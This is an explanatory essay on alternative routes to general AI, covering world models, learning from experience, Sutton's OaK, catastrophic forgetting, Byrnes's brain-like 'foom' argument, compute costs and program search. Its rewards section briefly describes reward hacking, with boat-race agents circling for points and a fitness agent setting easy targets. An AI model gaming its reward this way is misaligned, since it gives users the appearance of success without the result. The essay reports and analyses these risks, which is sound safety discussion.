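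In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed how incomplete such a model can be by training transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in New York. The Chinese overview *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) says a trained model could give reasonable directions from one place to another but did badly when it had to take a detour. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by its answers and found streets that don't exist. A transformer trained on random wandering learned a more accurate map than those trained on efficient routes. Klindt and colleagues got similar results with their simulated arm, so the problem may have more to do with narrow training data than with predicting tokens.

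Both experiments used small networks that learned a single task, and neither shows how good the world models of today's largest systems are. LeCun's own October study offers some indirect evidence. Qwen2.5-72B learned only from text, yet its overlap with DINOv2 was about 15 times the chance level, and language models' overlap with vision models generally increases with scale. Text evidently contains a good deal of information about the visible world. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that language models have no world model, but LeCun can still argue that their world models are unreliable, inefficient to learn and poorly suited to controlling a robot.

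### Data, compute and AMI Labs

Developers of world models still need scale. V-JEPA 2's average score on six recognition tests rose by 1.0 point when Assran and colleagues used 11 times as many videos, by 1.5 when they made the encoder about three times larger, and by 0.8 when they trained it for longer. Training the largest version entirely on long, high-resolution clips would have taken about 60 years on a single A100 chip. Assran and colleagues cut this to about seven years by using short, low-resolution clips for most of the training. At the chip's top speed, seven years is roughly 7 × 10^22 FLOP. A language model with 100 billion parameters, trained at the Chinchilla ratio, needs about 17 times as much compute.

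V-JEPA 2 took little compute to train by the standards of language models, but it is also far less capable, and nobody knows how much compute a JEPA would need to do a wide range of useful work. Video is plentiful, though recordings that include a robot's actions are scarce. Sixty-two hours of these recordings were enough for one type of robot arm working at a table, but other machines and tasks would need their own. A large laboratory could easily adopt the method, since V-JEPA 2 consists of transformers trained by gradient descent on ordinary AI chips.

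LeCun left Meta to start AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs and is its executive chairman. In March 2026 the Paris company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Tech Times. In June it had about a dozen staff and no product. In September Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models and one of the creators of V-JEPA 2, said it was still in a "research and building phase", ClawBeat reports. Its public output so far is research, including the October study, which came with code and a captioning demo.

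## Agents that learn from their own experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver think the strongest AI will learn mostly by acting and seeing what happens, whereas LeCun's models learn mostly by watching. Silver was once Sutton's student and led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026.

### The limit of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that a system can become competent in many fields by imitating people, but they doubt that imitation alone can take it much further. Developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality data that can improve a strong model. The data also doesn't include theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

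In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton conclude that AI needs a source of data that improves as the system improves. An agent's own attempts provide such data, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never did. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

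AlphaProof shows that a system can improve well beyond its human data by learning from experience. But it started with human proofs, so it is not evidence that a system would do better without them.

### What AlphaZero started with

The best precedent for learning without human examples is AlphaZero, which Silver's team introduced in 2017 and which mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It learned by repeating a simple cycle:

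1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability p for each move, along with a value v, its estimate of the final result.
2. A search program uses the network to explore about 800 continuations, then chooses a move. Its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
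4. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ q ln p, where q is the share of the search that went to each move. The network's estimates move towards the actual result, and its first guesses move towards what the search preferred.

A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from. AlphaZero learned without human games, a library of openings or handwritten rules for evaluating positions. After nine hours of training, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6.

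AlphaZero was given the rules, so it could simulate the result of any move perfectly. Every game ended with an unambiguous score, and because it played against itself, its opponent was always exactly as good as it was. It also had about 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games. A later DeepMind system, MuZero, learned its own model of each game and planned without being told the rules, but it still needed a clear score and a very large number of games.

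An earlier experiment tested the value of human data more directly. Silver's team trained one Go network to imitate expert players and another, AlphaGo Zero, only by self-play. The imitator was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that pure imitation limits how good a system can get. It is weaker evidence about systems that imitate first and then practise, as language models now do. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II, also began by imitating recordings of human games, because a beginner pressing buttons at random would almost never find a sensible strategy.

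### Reinforcement learning in language models

Language models already learn partly by reinforcement, so the disagreement is about how much of a system's knowledge should come from it. In the earliest version, people rated a model's answers, and training made highly rated answers more likely. Silver and Sutton object that the raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert who only reads a cake recipe, for example, may reject an unusual one that would have made an excellent cake. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether people who ate the cake liked it.

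Training on checkable tasks partly answers this objection, but each attempt is short and the model stops learning once it is deployed. Transformer describes this training as refining how a model reasons with what it knows, whereas Silver wants reinforcement learning to produce the intelligence itself.

The gap is narrowing. Silver and Sutton count it as reinforcement learning when an agent adapts to feedback within its context (the text it is working with), even if its parameters don't change. So a coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the mistake is already learning from experience in their sense. Developers are also starting to let models choose what to practise. *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that an Induction Labs model trained on experience it had found for itself beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on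 a benchmark of work in a computer terminal. Terminals suit this approach because commands take few resources to run and their results appear immediately.

### How OaK is meant to work

Sutton has gone further than the essay and sketched a complete agent called OaK ("Options and Knowledge"). In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he explained how an agent could learn while in use. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that he regards large-scale pretraining as a "dead end" for superintelligence.

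An OaK agent learns by reinforcement and starts with no knowledge of any particular world. The abstract of his lecture, published by MIT CSAIL, lists five steps by which it builds up more abstract ideas. Suppose the agent is a robot that fetches things in an office:

1. **Feature.** The agent combines things it already detects into something new. From "the handle has turned" and "there is a gap" it might construct "the door is open".
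2. **Subproblem.** It sets itself the task of making that feature true.
3. **Option.** It learns a solution by trial and error. An option is a pair (π, γ), where π is a way of behaving and γ is a rule for when to stop. Here π operates the handle and pushes, and γ stops the robot once the door is open.
4. **Model.** It learns to predict the outcome of the whole option, including where the robot will be afterwards and how much reward it will collect on the way.
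5. **Planning.** It uses these predictions to plan in large steps.

In the last step, the agent can estimate the worth of using option o in state s as

R(s, o) + Σ P(s′|s, o) V(s′)

R is the reward the agent expects while the option runs, P is the probability of ending in state s′, and V is the value of being in s′. The sum is over all states in which the option might end. If a robot needs 200 small movements to fetch a cup, with four choices for each, there are about 10^120 possible sequences. If it instead chooses three times from ten options, there are 1,000.

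The agent runs all five steps continuously. It ranks its features, drops the useless ones, and builds new ones from the rest. For example, "the door is open" could later become part of "the kitchen is accessible". This is how Sutton addresses the problem of making long plans, for which LeCun proposes a hierarchy of world models. In Sutton's version, the agent finds the levels of the hierarchy itself.

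OaK is still a research plan. According to the blogger galtay's notes on a 2025 talk, Sutton thought some parts were finished, but others would be finished only "if we could do continual deep learning and meta-learning", and for some he had many ideas but no specific proposal. Meta-learning means learning how to learn. In OaK, every parameter has its own learning speed, which the agent adjusts from experience, according to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025).

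Sutton seems to have become less confident in existing AI methods. In the 2025 essay, he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. When he founded Oak Lab in July 2026, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas" (BetaKit, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). If his later view is right, the era of experience could be much further away.

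### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, has few results so far, but in April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) names Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed as the lead investors and gives a valuation of $5.1 billion, including the new money. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything for itself, from basic motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs. Writing for Sequoia in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin explain that the superlearner will have no pretraining.

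In September, six senior researchers and managers joined Ineffable as "cofounders". Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). The company has no product, and Transformer expects it won't have one for quite some time. Its announcements so far have been about money, staff and computers, so the case for it depends on what its founders did at DeepMind.

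Ineffable and Oak Lab share a theory of learning but disagree about the hardware it requires. Oak Lab is working towards its 20-watt target, while Ineffable has arranged to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). If Silver's approach succeeds, training compute may matter as much as it does now.

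### Catastrophic forgetting

An agent that learns throughout its life has to keep what it has already learned, but neural networks often lose older abilities when trained on something new. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, happens because many tasks share the same parameters, and gradient descent changes those parameters to fit the current training data.

A network with two parameters is enough to show the effect. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 1. In task B the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0. Both parameters start at zero.

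| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B mixed together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network is large enough to learn both tasks, since it solves both perfectly in the last row. It forgets A in the second row only because nothing in the data for B reinforces what it learned about A. Developers avoid this in ordinary training by mixing all the data, and can reduce it later by replaying old examples. Oak Lab wants algorithms that don't store or replay old examples, which makes the problem harder.

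Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the end, no better than a simple linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small number of the least useful units to random values. This preserved the network's ability to learn, but it doesn't by itself stop a network from forgetting.

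### Why deployed models stay fixed

Forgetting is one reason companies freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. Another is that a safety evaluation applies to a particular set of parameters and may not hold after they change. A model that learned from all its users could also reveal one customer's secrets to another, or pick up bad behavior that someone deliberately taught it.

Separate models for each customer would avoid some of these problems but cost more to run, since a chip works most efficiently when it processes many users' requests with the same parameters. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that each customer would also have to start again whenever the developer released a better model, which now happens every few months. Companies can reduce the cost by training a small add-on for each customer and leaving the main model unchanged, but a small add-on can learn less.

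Meanwhile, developers rely on context and external memory. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person some 50 hours to read. An agent can also save notes to a file and search them later. This works well for anything someone can write down, such as a customer's preferences, the layout of a program or the reason an earlier attempt failed. It may be enough for much office work.

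Keeping notes works less well for skills. Nobody becomes a good violinist by rereading notes from past lessons, because the skill consists of many small adjustments that the notes don't capture. The agent also has to realise that it needs a particular note, whereas knowledge in its parameters affects its behaviour without being looked up.

### Two methods that keep learning

*Nested Learning*, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published in 2025, describes a network in which some blocks update after every short stretch of text and others only after much longer ones. The fast blocks can take in recent information while the slow ones retain older knowledge. The test model, Hope, had 1.3 billion parameters and averaged 57.2% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 52.3% for a transformer of the same size. But Titans, an earlier Google design that also updates its memory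 as it reads, scored 56.8%, so the new idea can explain only a little of the gain. The tests also consist of separate questions, so a good score doesn't show that a model can accumulate knowledge over months.

Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested lasting changes more directly in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model reads a passage, writes notes on it, trains on those notes, and then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing notes that lead to better answers. Accuracy was 33.5% when the model trained only on the passage and 47.0% when it also trained on notes it wrote after reinforcement learning. But when it trained on several passages one after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that this method doesn't solve.

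Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026) that AI systems lack more than a learning rule. Engineers now decide what a model should study, in what order and by which method, whereas an animal decides this for itself. The researchers propose an agent with one system that learns by observation, another that learns by acting, and a third that switches between them using internal signals such as uncertainty. Their design is a compromise between LeCun's approach and Sutton's. Observation would reduce the agent's need for trial and error, and acting would teach it things it couldn't learn by watching. They haven't built the agent, and the third system, which has to replace the engineers' judgement, is the least familiar part.

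### Byrnes on imitation

Steven Byrnes, who also expects a cheap, brain-like form of AI, argues that training a model to imitate people can't produce a continual learner. A person's brain changes over a year, and their behaviour changes with it. A model with fixed parameters can copy what people do at each stage of that change, but it lacks the process that takes them from one stage to the next.

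AlphaZero illustrates the difficulty. A network could be trained to predict AlphaZero's moves at every point in AlphaZero's training, then used to predict later moves with its own parameters frozen. To predict how AlphaZero would play after another million games, the network would have to work out internally what AlphaZero would learn from them. That amounts to running AlphaZero's whole learning algorithm inside a network built to predict the next move.

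On a small scale, imitation can do some of this. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on complete records of reinforcement learning agents improving at simple tasks. Given a new task of the same type, the transformer improved with practice even though its parameters stayed fixed. The tasks were small enough for the relevant history to fit in its context. This result weakens the claim that imitation can never produce learning, but learning a profession is very different from learning these tasks, so Byrnes's practical point largely stands.

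The usual reply is that laboratories don't have to rely on imitation, because they can change a model's parameters whenever they like and already do so during reinforcement learning. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that the obstacle to continual learning is "more a matter of practicality and economics" than a technical limit, and that companies would find it much more attractive if scaling began to fail. Byrnes doesn't think anyone can turn the later stages of language model training into real continual learning, but he keeps that belief separate from his argument about imitation.

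The reply is right about what laboratories are free to try, but it is much less certain that they would succeed quickly, because a useful continual learner also has to learn from few examples. Another commenter imagines an agent that learns 100 times more slowly than a person. If a person needs five to ten demonstrations to learn a task, that agent would need 500 to 1,000, which no employer would accept. If laboratories can already update parameters but can't yet do it efficiently enough, the delay is technical as well as economic.

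### Rewards and the speed of the world

AlphaZero's reward was easy to define, but it is much harder to say what number an agent should maximise when its job is to run a hospital or give good advice. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could set the reward by combining measurements from the world to suit each user's goal. If someone wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct the combination over time.

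This makes rewards more flexible, but an agent can still find ways to score well without doing what people want. In an early OpenAI experiment described by Transformer, agents in a boat race circled to collect points instead of finishing. A fitness agent could similarly learn to please its user by setting easy targets. Silver and Sutton concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Adam Marblestone told Transformer that language models pick up roughly normal human values from human text. A superlearner that never imitated people would lack that advantage.

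The other objection is that real-world experience accumulates slowly. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. At an hour a game, playing that many games one after another would take about 5,000 years. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and still makes mistakes that a human driver wouldn't.

Running many agents at once speeds up learning if they can pool what they learn. A million copies of an agent collect over a century of experience every hour. This suits software and mathematics, where computers can supply the tasks and check the results. It helps much less when each result takes a long time to arrive. Silver and Sutton give the example of new drugs, which need real trials however well AI designs them, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. Even if their approach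 works, it could therefore speed up progress in programming years before it has a comparable effect on medicine.

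## A brain-like learning algorithm that needs little compute

Silver's company is renting powerful chips to build an agent that learns everything for itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks a single gaming graphics card would probably be enough if somebody found the right algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a small group will find it and go from unimpressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects this to take two years at most. "Foom" is slang for such a jump. In older versions of the idea, an AI improves itself over and over, but Byrnes thinks the jump would happen even without that. His argument has five steps:

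1. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere.
2. That algorithm must be simple enough for the human genome to specify.
3. Language models don't implement it and won't reach superintelligence, however far developers scale them.
4. An AI that did implement it could teach itself any skill, so very little work would separate the first impressive system from superintelligence.
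5. A human-level AI of this kind would need about as much computing power as one gaming card supplies, even for training.

The first two steps have the most evidence behind them, while the last two make the most difference to a forecast.

### One algorithm in a small genome

The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks these units start out with more or less random connections and become specialised through learning. The genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, which is too little to set each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) individually, so it can only provide a building plan and a way of learning. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans have used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets.

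Critics answer that biology is full of hidden complexity. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that only about a megabyte of DNA codes for the brain, but warns that decoding it may take a long time. Another suggests that the brain could depend on 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared, and a machine with only some of them should be partly intelligent. Byrnes replies that such a machine would still be worse than a language model, so few people would notice it until nearly all the parts were in place. The size of the genome limits the algorithm's length but is a poor guide to when people will find it.

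One objection is that somebody would probably have found such a powerful algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, years after they first became possible, but he gives a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize.

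AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof supports Byrnes in one respect, since it shows that a problem can resist experts for generations and still have a solution. But it counts against his prediction that language models would help to find the next paradigm only in the way that programming libraries and search engines do, because AI that can contribute to such an important proof is more than a tool of that kind. If AI also finds the cortex's algorithm, it will probably do so at a large laboratory that can run thousands of AI researchers at once, not in a small group that nobody is watching.

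### Whether transformers already do what the cortex does

Like Silver and Sutton, Byrnes doubts that imitating human text can take language models far beyond existing human knowledge. His example of something they will never do is founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. In a June 2026 note added to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he withdrew the word "plateau" because language models might keep improving at some things indefinitely, as chess engines do, and still be bad at other things that matter more.

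Recent mathematical discoveries are hard to reconcile with a limit at existing human knowledge. They are compatible with the revised claim, because a computer can check a proof but can't quickly check a business plan. Byrnes keeps some of his reasons private because he fears they could help someone build dangerous AI, so outsiders can't fully assess this step of his argument.

One objection is that transformers may already do much of what the cortex does. A commenter quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who says machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter notes that several other architectures match the transformer but don't do much better, which suggests that most progress comes from scale. Another commenter, who has modelled the basal ganglia (a group of structures beneath the cortex), thinks the cortex and the transformer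 both build a large predictive model of the world. On that view, language models lack something like the brain's deeper regions, and developers could reach AGI by adding it to an existing model.

Byrnes replies that AI researchers already know what the other regions contribute, such as learning from rewards, and use it wherever it helps. He concludes that the missing ingredient must be in the cortex. But researchers can know about an ability without being able to reproduce it well, as with continual learning.

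His best evidence that people don't learn as language models do is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without exposure to a grammatical language. A language model trained on text without grammar would not invent a grammar. This shows that the brain contributes something of its own to language, but not that language models need the same thing to do useful work.

### From the first signs to superintelligence

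Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and any of them can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research project first. Byrnes expects the same of brain-like AI. He estimates that researchers would need between 0 and 30 person-years of work to get from the first system clearly relevant to AGI to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes language models lead the way, puts the work needed for the same step at millions of person-years.

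Byrnes bases this estimate on the idea that a brain-like AI would have to reach human understanding without imitating people, as AlphaZero did in chess. An algorithm that could reach that level could probably keep improving past it. Its developers could also give it more neurons, run it faster or make copies that share what they learn.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the fullest reply in the comments. He argued that new methods usually work badly at first. An early brain-like algorithm might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain, so developers would first make it useful on a very large cluster, perhaps combined with a language model. Greenblatt expects this to happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He gives about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips will go from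 unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group builds powerful AI.

Go gives a rough idea of how fast an AI can pass through the human range. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute improved AlphaGo Zero by two to four standard deviations of human skill. (A player two standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of players.) At that rate, going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase once it matches top experts. He explains in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, the same improvement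 as in Go would take about 40,000 times as much compute.

Whether that would be slow depends on how much compute the algorithm needs when it first works. Suppose a researcher's algorithm matched a skilled human using ten H100s. If it ran well across many chips, a laboratory with 100,000 of them could multiply the compute by 10,000 almost at once. But if the first success already needed the largest cluster in the world, further progress would have to wait for new chips or better algorithms. The disagreement about speed therefore comes largely from different expectations about how much compute the first good version will need.

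Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that allows impressive results but then holds the AI below superintelligence for years, and he can't think of one. Once researchers understood the cortex in outline, he says, they could quickly fill in the details from about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. He also doubts that imitation would help, because someone who automatically repeated whatever they heard would learn less than someone who noticed their own confusion and asked a question.

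Greenblatt has the better precedents. Developers have often combined imitation with reinforcement learning, and in both chess and Go, AI took many years to progress from the level of weak human players to that of the best. Byrnes's failure to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that none exists, especially for an algorithm that nobody has written down yet.

### What a human lifetime of learning would cost

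Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. His main method starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 electrical spikes per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, reproducing the brain's work takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

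In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues for a lower figure, with 10^14 FLOP per second as a conservative upper limit. His reason is that engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could program it directly instead of simulating neurons. He compares this to emulating the Super Nintendo, a games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A nearly perfect simulation of the console ran poorly on a 3-gigahertz computer, while less exact emulators could run the games well at 25 megahertz. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card can perform 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, and Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a computer with one of these cards could run a human-level AI at human speed.

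We can estimate the compute in a human's education by multiplying the brain's speed by 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. That gives roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP with Byrnes's estimate of the speed and 6 × 10^23 with Carlsmith's. A commonly used round figure of 3 × 10^23 lies between them. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* priced that amount of compute at about $200,000 and expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years.

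It probably costs more than $200,000 now. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that speed, 3 × 10^23 FLOP takes about 208,000 chip-hours and costs about $570,000.

The brain's computing speed is the largest uncertainty. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers gives an estimate at the high extreme, 10^21 FLOP per second, which Byrnes disputes in *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*. The table uses the same rental price for the whole range.

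| Estimate of the brain's speed | FLOP per second | FLOP in 20 years | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | $12,000 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10^14 | 6 × 10^22 | $120,000 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | $1.2 million |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | $120 million |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | 6 × 10^29 | $1.2 trillion |

Carlsmith gives a less than 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP per second. But all these estimates assume that engineers can build systems that learn as efficiently as the brain, and human designs are often much less efficient than nature's. Partly for that reason, the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model allowed about 10^28 FLOP for a lifetime of learning, as Epoch AI explains, and gave only 5% weight to this being enough.

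The single gaming card is the weakest part of Byrnes's case. He expects training to take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. An RTX 4090 would need nearly eight years for that, even at full speed. Byrnes thinks researchers would more likely use about ten H100s, which could finish in a little over three weeks at full speed.

Memory might also be a problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. He raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* adds that graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic, whereas brain activity is sparse, with most connections idle at any moment.

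Jacob Cannell, another critic, thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics processors because of the memory it needs. Renting 1,000 H100s costs about $2 million a month, which thousands of companies could afford. Brain-like AI could therefore still be cheap even if Byrnes's estimate of a single card is too low by a factor of 1,000.

Having enough compute doesn't bring the algorithm any closer, however. Training Chinchilla in 2022 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which equals roughly 20 years of human learning at Carlsmith's middle figure. Laboratories have had a human lifetime of compute for years, so if Byrnes is right, they still lack an idea for how the algorithm would work.

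### Compute thresholds and chip controls

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need special oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26 FLOP. A training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP is about 33 times smaller than the European threshold and 333 times smaller than the Californian one. Thresholds low enough to cover it would also cover Chinchilla and many other ordinary models. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its abilities, but officials would first have to know that the model existed.

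Controls on chip exports would also have less effect. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Nvidia had reportedly sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to people with gaming computers. More chips would still be an advantage, because a larger brain-like AI would probably be smarter and a bigger cluster could run more copies. A government could use export controls to preserve that advantage, but it couldn't rely on them to stop others from getting human-level AI.

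Byrnes also fears that a pause on very large training runs would backfire by pushing researchers towards better algorithms. He would rather persuade them not to publish their most important ideas. If Greenblatt is right, however, the first dangerous versions will need large clusters, so rules covering those clusters would apply when they matter most. The rules would become less effective as the algorithm became more efficient.

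### Safety methods and human motives

Many current safety methods depend on the human concepts and norms that language models learn from text, and on reasoning that people can read. A brain-like AI that learned from its own experience might lack both. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that an approach based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous", and that we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising models trained on human text.

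Safety tests would also be less reliable, since an AI that kept learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out a week later. Byrnes doubts that companies would release a brain-like AI before it became superintelligent, since it would improve too quickly to be worth turning into a product. Developers would then have little experience with weaker versions. He doesn't expect those versions to help much with safety research, because by the time they were capable enough to help, they could more easily invent superintelligence. He concludes that researchers should work out how to control such systems before anyone knows how to build them.

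A more hopeful view is that engineers might be able to reproduce human compassion and guilt in a brain-like AI, since both come from brains. Byrnes takes this possibility seriously and studies how the brain produces social drives, which he attributes largely to innate circuits outside the cortex. A company could therefore copy the cortex's learning algorithm, which makes the AI capable, and leave out the circuits that make people care about one another. Safety would then depend on whether researchers understood those circuits before somebody found the learning algorithm. Even a faithful copy of human motives would carry some risk, since people with ordinary social feelings have often abused power over others.

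## Program search, symbolic reasoning and probabilistic programs

Byrnes thinks AI lacks the brain's learning algorithm. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, thinks it lacks a good way to build new programs from reusable parts. Gary Marcus has long argued for rules and variables, and other researchers favour either concept graphs or programs that reason with probabilities. They all think general intelligence needs explicit structures that a system can take apart and recombine when it meets something new.

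*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) places AI methods on a spectrum from symbolic to neural. In symbolic AI, people write facts and skills as code. Neural AI starts with little built-in knowledge and learns from large amounts of data. Neurosymbolic AI combines the two, in the hope of getting both rigour and flexibility.

In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus illustrated neural networks' lack of variables. Suppose we train a small network to copy binary numbers but show it only even ones, which all end in 0. It learns that the last digit of the answer is always 0, so it turns 1111 into 1110. The program "return x" copies every number correctly, because x can stand for anything. The example is a weaker criticism of large language models, whose training data contain copying in so many forms that gaps like this are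 rare.

### Searching for a program

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He wants a neural network to suggest promising programs and a search to test them.

Suppose a puzzle on a 3 × 3 grid comes with two solved examples. In example 1, a red cell in the top left corner becomes a blue cell in the top right. In example 2, a red cell halfway down the left edge becomes a blue cell halfway down the right edge. The solver has five operations: mirror the grid left to right, flip it top to bottom, rotate it a quarter turn clockwise, drop all coloured cells to the bottom, and change red to blue.

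The search starts with the shortest programs. No single operation works, because the cell has to move and also change colour. There are 25 programs with two operations, including these four:

| Program | Result for example 1 | Result for example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror, then recolour | Blue, top right (correct) | Blue, middle right (correct) |
| Rotate, then recolour | Blue, top right (correct) | Blue, top centre (wrong) |
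| Flip, then recolour | Blue, bottom left (wrong) | Blue, middle left (wrong) |
| Mirror, then rotate | Red, bottom right (wrong) | Red, bottom centre (wrong) |

Only mirroring and recolouring, in either order, fits both examples. The solver then applies that program to a new grid to get its answer.

Trying every program is easy with five operations and two steps. With 150 operations and eight steps, there are about 2.6 × 10^17 programs, and a computer testing a million a second would need about 8,000 years to try them all. If a neural network could use the examples to narrow each step to five likely operations, only 390,625 programs would remain, and the search would take less than half a second. The network has to be reliable, though, because if its five suggestions include the right operation 90% of the time at each step, they will include it at all eight steps only 43% of the time.

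Reusing parts of earlier programs also shortens the search. If the solver had saved four useful two-step combinations from earlier puzzles as new operations, an eight-step program made of those four would need only four steps. Even an unguided search through all four-step programs would then take about nine minutes.

### Programs that reason with probabilities

Example 1 of the grid puzzle fits both mirroring and rotation, so a probabilistic solver can give each rule a probability of one half until more evidence is available. Probabilistic programming extends this idea to much more complex problems. An engineer writes a program that makes random choices, such as where to place the objects in a room, and then computes what a camera would see. Given a real picture, an inference algorithm works backwards to find the choices that probably produced it. One common algorithm keeps many guesses,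 gives more weight to those that fit the data, and replaces the worst with copies of the best.

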